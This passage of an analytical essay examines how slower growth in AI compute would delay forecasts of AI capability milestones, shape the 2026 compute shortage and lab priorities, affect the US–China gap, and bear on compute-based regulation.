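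The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude, but two families are a small sample, and the paper doesn't treat the evidence as decisive. The fit also tests only the link between training compute and the horizon, not the more contested assumption that algorithms improve in step with experiment compute. The same data imply that algorithms multiply effective compute 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% interval, from about 2× to 37×, is too wide to support firm conclusions.

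### The forecast from OpenAI's plans

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's spending on R&D compute since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For later years they used the company's projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed spending would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 pace. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and then slows.

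If compute growth slows, AI that can complete one-week tasks with 50% reliability would arrive two years later than the old trend implies. AI that can complete one-month tasks with the same reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and reaching 80% reliability on those tasks would take seven years longer than the old trend implies.

The slowdown delays distant milestones most because it affects only the doublings that come after it begins. In the earlier example, each of those doublings takes 16.5 months instead of seven, which adds 9.5 months. A milestone two doublings into the slowdown is therefore delayed by 19 months, and one six doublings into it by almost five years. Requiring higher reliability lengthens the delay in the same way. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, it needs two more doublings to reach the same length of task, and both are likely to fall in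 the slow period.

OpenAI's plans have probably grown since then. The Information's headline put OpenAI's computing costs at $350 billion, and the company's spending commitments through the end of the decade now total about $750 billion, though the two figures may not cover the same things. If they did, and compute in 2030 were twice what the forecast assumed, the horizon would be roughly one doubling further along. A given horizon would then arrive seven months sooner at the old pace, and much sooner than that once doublings had slowed.

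### Do the assumptions still hold?

The model assumes a steady ratio between growth in the horizon and growth in compute. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days, 1.5 times as fast as its trend since 2019, while the growth of the largest training runs stayed on trend. So the ratio has risen, unless growth in experiment compute sped up enough to explain the difference. With a higher ratio, a compute slowdown would still lengthen the doubling time by the same factor, but the delay would be shorter. If the doubling time starts at 4.3 months, the same fall in compute growth raises it to about ten months instead of 16.5. But if easy gains from reinforcement learning caused the speed-up and are now running out, the old ratio may be a better guide to the years after 2027.

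Labs have also changed how they divide compute between training and experiments. OpenAI's total compute grew much faster than its flagship training runs in 2024 and 2025. In a slowdown, a lab could reverse this shift by moving compute from experiments to training. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training takes a tenth of R&D compute. A lab that doubled this share would lengthen its horizon by 37%, or about three months of progress at the old pace, and would lose only a ninth of its experiment compute.

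The signs of levelling at the top matter more. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for diminishing returns, it matched the data slightly better (R² of 0.972), and the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. If each further increase in compute adds less, every milestone takes more compute to reach, and more of them fall after the slowdown. They therefore treat the delay in their main forecast as a lower bound if returns diminish. The record of the best models doesn't show diminishing returns so far. Their time horizons have grown faster since the paper came out, though better algorithms could be masking a weaker response to compute.

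The delay also depends on how fast algorithms improve once compute growth slows. The next table repeats the worked example, in which compute growth falls from 3.5× to 1.7× a year, under different assumptions about algorithmic progress. In the row that includes researchers, compute has two-thirds of the weight in producing ideas, and staff numbers grow 1.6× a year throughout.

| Algorithms | Doubling time before | After |
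|---|---|---|
| Depend only on experiment compute | 7 months | 16.5 months |
| Depend on compute and human researchers | 7 months | 15 months |
| Improve 3× a year whatever happens to compute | 7 months | 10 months |
| Improve 10× a year whatever happens to compute | 7 months | 9 months |

Growth in the number of human researchers makes little difference. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if staff kept growing, halving compute growth would cut the horizon's growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. Their calculation swaps the weights on labour and compute, and correcting this makes the cut nearer 47%. But if progress in algorithms doesn't depend on compute at all, most of the delay disappears.

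The model also excludes a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems speed up their own development without more chips. This assumption looks weaker than it did in 2025. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

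Anthropic's total spending on compute doesn't easily explain this either. It has grown by an average of about 4.3× a year since 2023, with little change in pace, so under the proportional rule progress should have been steady too.

Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

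Even if METR is right, compute growth may still matter as much as before, because AI researchers need chips too. The acceleration at Anthropic happened while its compute was growing rapidly, so it doesn't show what would happen without that growth. OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. By that measure, the agents are worth about as much as three months of compute growth at 4× a year. That is a useful gain, but far smaller than the loss from a slowdown lasting several years.

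### A recalculation from the end of 2026

Newer data change the starting point substantially. Naam reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The table uses a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of nine hours at the end of 2026. It assumes a lab's R&D compute grows 4× a year through 2027, since companies have already signed contracts for much of that capacity. From January 2028, compute growth either continues at 4× a year, slows to 2.5×, or falls to 1.49× because spending is flat. The table counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

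| Doubling time until 2028 | Milestone | Compute stays at 4× | Slows to 2.5× | Slows to 1.49× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 months | One month, 50% success | September 2027 | September 2027 | September 2027 |
| 4.3 months | One month, 80% success | July 2028 | October 2028 | October 2029 |
| 4.3 months | One year, 50% success | January 2029 | July 2029 | July 2031 |
| 7 months | One month, 50% success | March 2028 | April 2028 | September 2028 |
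| 7 months | One month, 80% success | June 2029 | March 2030 | early 2033 |
| 7 months | One year, 50% success | April 2030 | June 2031 | December 2035 |

A slowdown would now barely delay Whitfill and colleagues' clearest example, the one-month task at 50% reliability. Horizons rose so quickly in 2026 that AI would reach this milestone in 2027 or 2028 on either trend, and even flat spending would delay it by six months at most. A fall to 2.5× would delay harder milestones by three to 14 months, while flat spending would delay them by 15 months to almost six years.

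The dates are no more reliable than their starting points, which come from converting scores on one benchmark into scores on another, above the range where METR trusts its own measurements. The dates also assume that algorithmic progress would slow immediately, but it would slow gradually, so the delays would be a little shorter.

The delay could be much longer for real work. Naam's figure of 16 minutes at OpenAI is more than nine doublings short of one-month tasks at 80% success. If compute kept growing 4× a year and the length of tasks agents can do doubled every seven months, they would reach one-month tasks in mid-2032. If spending went flat in 2028, they would not reach them until 2043. People who doubt that benchmarks reflect real ability think AI has further to go, so they have more reason to care about compute growth.

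### How other forecasts respond

Forecasters derived AGI dates from compute growth well before METR's measure existed. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI with general human-level ability (AGI), and divided the remaining gap in compute by the growth rate of effective compute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this put AGI in the 2050s. Davidson's 2023 version accounted for AI speeding up its own development and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, most of Cotra's assumptions held up well, but her date now looks about twenty years too late.

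A forecast that divides the doublings of effective compute still needed by the doublings per year is very sensitive to the growth rate. A wait of 33 years from 2020 becomes 16 or 17 if effective compute doubles twice as often as assumed, and 66 if it doubles half as often. The effect is smaller if only physical compute slows. If algorithms keep improving 3× a year, a fall in training compute growth from 5× to 2.5× a year makes the wait about a third longer.

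*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by 一色, describes the December 2025 forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The model includes physical limits such as shortages of electricity and chips and delays in building data centres. Its median dates were May 2031 for an AI that can do software development almost on its own, and July 2034 for superintelligence. 一色 says these were about four years later than the group's earlier dates and attributes the difference to the physical limits, but this doesn't show how much of it came from compute alone.

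The group's forecasts have since moved earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes its November 2026 update. All the forecasters in the update expect an AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Eli Lifland's median had been around 2030. METR's findings at Anthropic were the biggest reason for the change. thezvi thinks 2027 is possible but less likely than not.

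The proportional rule gives a rough idea of how much these dates depend on compute. If all progress ran at half speed from January 2028, a 2027 date wouldn't change, but May 2031 would move to autumn 2034, and July 2034 to early 2041. Those delays are probably too long for the AI Futures model, because it already includes some slowing of compute growth and accounts for AI systems speeding up research.

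## What else would change if compute growth slowed?

Slower compute growth would also affect who can use AI, which developers lead, and how well governments can regulate them. The 2026 shortage gives a small preview. Compute was still growing fast, but demand grew faster, so labs had to ration it.

### The shortage of 2026

In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, May 2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that the world's capacity for inference was growing about 3.4× a year, while use was growing about 10× a year. They measured both in *tokens*, the pieces of text that models read and write.

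Emberson and Sevilla estimated supply by calculating how many tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI compute, could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open Chinese model. A model reads a whole request at once, and the chips' arithmetic speed limits how fast it can do so. It then writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch the model's parameters and stored calculations about the earlier text, so memory speed is usually the limit. Emberson and Sevilla assumed that the slower of arithmetic and memory determines the total time, then adjusted their calculation to match 111 real test runs. In those runs, the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

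How fast the chips can generate text depends heavily on the length of the requests. They could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, as in a long coding session. A shift from chatbots to agents can therefore use up capacity even if the amount of output stays the same.

The evidence on demand is weaker. Google's token count and an outside estimate for all providers both grew about tenfold in a year, but nobody knows how many of those tokens came from small, cheap models. Prices also changed, which affects how many tokens people use. Epoch AI says the article gives its authors' views, not the institute's.

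By the estimate's own figures, those Nvidia chips could have handled all known traffic at the end of 2025 if requests were short or medium-length, so the estimate doesn't show that the world had run out of capacity. But labs also need chips for research, customers tend to use the models at the same hours, and the leading labs' models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. At these rates, demand would also gain on supply by a factor of 2.9 a year, which would use up even a tenfold surplus in about two years.

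By Epoch AI's later measure, capacity for running agents grew 4.6× in the year to mid-2026, still less than half the growth in tokens. Capacity growth will probably slow. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much of this capacity as those sold a year earlier. A GB300 can serve eight times as many agent requests as the older H200, but Nvidia's next generation improves on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

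Labs were already rationing compute by then. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that Anthropic limited access at busy times, restricted free use and raised some prices. In April its service was down for about 30 minutes a day, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI dropped Sora, but when Anthropic capped peak-hour use, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios. So the shortage didn't hit every lab equally. It also reached China, where one leading AI app made free users who hit their limit wait a week, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again*.

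The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, found that since January rents had risen 160% for the H200, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. In a balanced market, the 49% yearly improvement in compute per dollar would have cut the rent of any given chip by about a third.

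A future slowdown would look like this only if chips, power or buildings were in short supply. If it happened instead because buyers ran out of money or customers, the price of renting compute would fall and labs would have little reason to ration it.

### Users, experiments and training

In principle, a lab should move chips between serving users, running experiments and training models until one more chip would be worth the same in each. Those values are hard to compare, because customers pay this month, while an experiment may not produce anything useful until next year, if ever.

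Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, with 40 serving users and 60 for research and training, which is Dylan Patel's estimate of the usual split. A year later, its customers want three times as much. If the lab's compute has grown 4×, it can give them 120 units and still raise research and training from 60 units to 280. If its compute has only doubled, serving every customer leaves 80 units for research and training. Halving the growth in total compute from 4× to 2× therefore cuts the growth in compute for research and training from 4.7× to 1.3×. The lab could keep research and training at 60% of the total, but then it would have to turn away a third of the demand.

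The forecasts of delay in the previous section assume that labs keep these shares constant. If labs give customers priority instead, a slowdown would delay new models by more than those forecasts imply.

Labs have tried to avoid the choice by using their chips more evenly. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, according to Axios's source. But disputes over compute have become common. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. Hindustan Times also reports that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research. These accounts come mostly from unnamed people at one company. Still, long-term research is easy to cut, and a lab would look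 there for the next method that, like reasoning, needs little compute at first.

Training and serving users also increasingly compete for the same kind of hardware. American developers now devote more than half of their compute to reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. That figure is probably a share of training compute, since serving customers takes so much of the total. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at tasks, which uses chips in the same way as answering users, so a shortage of inference capacity also limits training.

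### Would the leaders or the followers gain?

When chips are scarce, companies that already have them gain an advantage. Cloud companies used to rent out small clusters without long commitments, but they now require multi-year contracts and often up to 30% of the payment upfront. One start-up backed by Y Combinator needed 120 chips for two months and couldn't find a suitable contract. Even large labs have to ask rivals for chips. Anthropic rents from SpaceX and also approached Meta, which decided not to share its chips for now.

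Shortages also lead some companies to reserve more capacity than they need because they don't trust their suppliers to deliver, which makes the shortage worse for everyone else.

If a lack of money slowed compute growth, labs behind the leaders would do better. The leaders could no longer outspend them so easily, and labs that had ordered too many chips would rent out the spare ones cheaply.

Followers are already fairly close. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks models whose parameters anyone can download. On its general capability index, the best of them were about three months behind the best closed models in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months in October 2026. These figures may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose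 questions developers can't train on.

Most of the leading open models are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a similar lag, though the United States has about 16 times as much AI compute.

That lag is much smaller than the difference in compute suggests. If compute were the only source of progress and grew 5× a year, a sixteenfold gap would put China 21 months behind. If algorithms also improved 3× a year, and Chinese labs had the same ones as American labs, the lag would be about 12 months.

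Distillation probably explains much of the rest, because it lets Chinese developers skip some of the expensive reinforcement learning behind American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't use distillation or otherwise follow the United States, for example by copying methods that American labs have already proved. American labs are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though they may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag could grow to nine months.

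China's own chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and will have 141,000 in early 2028. By then Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million. A Chinese site would have only about 40% of the compute of an American site with the same power, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

Memory holds Huawei back most. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73× in 2026 to 11× in 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3× to 9×. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives a 99-fold difference, so China's own memory supply would let Huawei produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia that year. The United States could increase China's compute faster than Chinese factories can by allowing chip exports. The Council on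 Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make at home until at least 2028.

If compute growth slowed everywhere, the leaders' advantage would stay the same size but last longer. With compute growing 2.5× a year instead of 5×, the 12-month lag in the example becomes about 16 months, because followers take longer to reach the leaders' current level.

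If only American growth slowed, China would catch up, but not quickly. Suppose American compute grew 2.5× a year and Chinese compute grew 4×, a rate China would find very hard to manage. China would still need almost six years to close a sixteenfold gap, and its labs would have fewer new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore argues that the United States could restrict its labs' compute and lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it. Halving a lab's compute sets it back only about five months when compute grows 5× a year.

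### The case for "by about 2030 or much later"

*Transformative AI* usually means AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Some forecasters think it will arrive either by about 2030, while compute is growing fast, or much later. Nobody knows how much effective compute it needs. If each further tenfold increase is equally likely to be enough, the chance of reaching transformative AI in a given year depends on how many tenfold increases occur that year, so the chance drops when growth slows.

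Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes the speed of growth so far to reserves that existed when ChatGPT came out. The world already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, had factories that could switch to AI chips, and had an enormous amount of digital text. AI companies could use these reserves quickly, but only once. The article's estimate that AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022 is probably too high, since Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3× yearly growth would give about 200-fold. But the reserves are clearly shrinking, because making more AI chips now requires new plants.

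The table shows how the yearly chance, as seen from today, changes with compute growth. It starts from a 10% chance at current growth, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Growth in training compute | Yearly chance if algorithms slow in proportion | If algorithms keep improving 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 10% | 10% |
| 2.5× a year | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| 1.49× a year (flat spending) | 2.5% | 5.5% |

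If compute grew 5× a year for the four years to the end of 2030, the chance over that period would be 40%. If spending then went flat and algorithmic progress also slowed, the next 40% would take 16 years.

One reply is that the stock of chips keeps growing even if spending doesn't, almost sixfold in three years in the earlier example. The argument is based only on increases in effective compute, but researchers can also make discoveries with the chips they already have. Reasoning models arrived while most flagship training runs were barely growing. A very large stock of chips would allow many experiments every year, so the yearly chance might fall less than the table suggests. It would still fall if each discovery takes more experiments than the last.

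Another reply is that AI systems may take over the research. OpenAI reports that its agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involve launching them and 25% of those that involve writing code to serve models. These agents also use a lot of compute. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher's use cost $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. That would be $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. If automated research succeeds before compute growth slows, it makes an early date more likely, which fits the first half of the argument, but if it succeeds afterwards, it weakens the second half.

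A slowdown would also be gradual, because labs have signed contracts for years ahead and algorithmic progress would take time to respond. In the table, a fall in growth from 5× to 2.5× a year lowers the yearly chance by less than half, so the end of 2030 is not a sharp cutoff. The argument that the yearly chance is higher while compute grows quickly seems right. But "much later" is a fair description only if spending nearly stops growing and algorithmic progress slows with it.

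### Rules that depend on compute

Governments can limit chips and data centres more easily than ideas, because chips are physical objects that a few companies make. Such limits slow AI only as far as progress depends on compute. Local votes against data centres could unintentionally have a similar effect.

Other rules use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) forecast how many notable models would pass a higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP. If trends continued, there would be about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. If investment in the largest clusters levelled off, there would be 61 by 2030. That scenario also assumes that developers release fewer models, so slower investment alone would reduce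 the number by less.

A slowdown would make a fixed threshold easier to administer, because regulators would have fewer models to check. But it wouldn't make the threshold a better measure of what a model can do. GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ and scores 146, according to Epoch AI. The European threshold alone would cover GPT-4 but not the more capable DeepSeek-V3.2.

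Regulators could adjust the threshold, but whether they should raise or lower it depends on its purpose. To catch only the largest models, they would have to raise it as fast as training compute grows, about 5× a year. To catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, they would have to lower it as fast as algorithms improve, perhaps 3× to 10× a year. Slower compute growth would make the first kind of threshold easier to maintain, but it would help with the second only if algorithms also improved more slowly.

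The falling cost of using AI creates a similar problem for limits on chips. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a given score on one difficult science test falls about 13-fold a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, though the data only go back to 2023. If dangerous abilities get cheaper at anything like that rate, limits on chips can delay their spread, but not for long. IFP, an American think tank, proposes tighter chip controls and monitoring of compute, along with measures against distillation and investment in society's resilience to AI.

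The effect of chip controls would also depend on whether the slowdown came with a shortage or a glut of compute. A country without access to American chips has few alternatives during a shortage, but during a glut the owners of idle data centres have an incentive to look for customers abroad. This may already be happening on a small scale, since Tom's Hardware reports that tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies have left spare capacity in Asia.

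Some people want to slow AI deliberately. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports the argument of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that democracies can do so only by as much as their lead over China. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. A worldwide chip shortage would slow everyone without any agreement. It would also lengthen the American lead in months, which on Amodei's reasoning would leave more room for a deliberate slowdown.

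In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations, more than capability, will determine how fast it affects society. If they are right, a compute slowdown would delay AI's effects by less than it delays new abilities, because businesses would still be learning to use the models they already have. But using those models also takes compute. If use keeps growing faster than inference capacity, some organisations that are ready to adopt AI agents won't be able to afford them.
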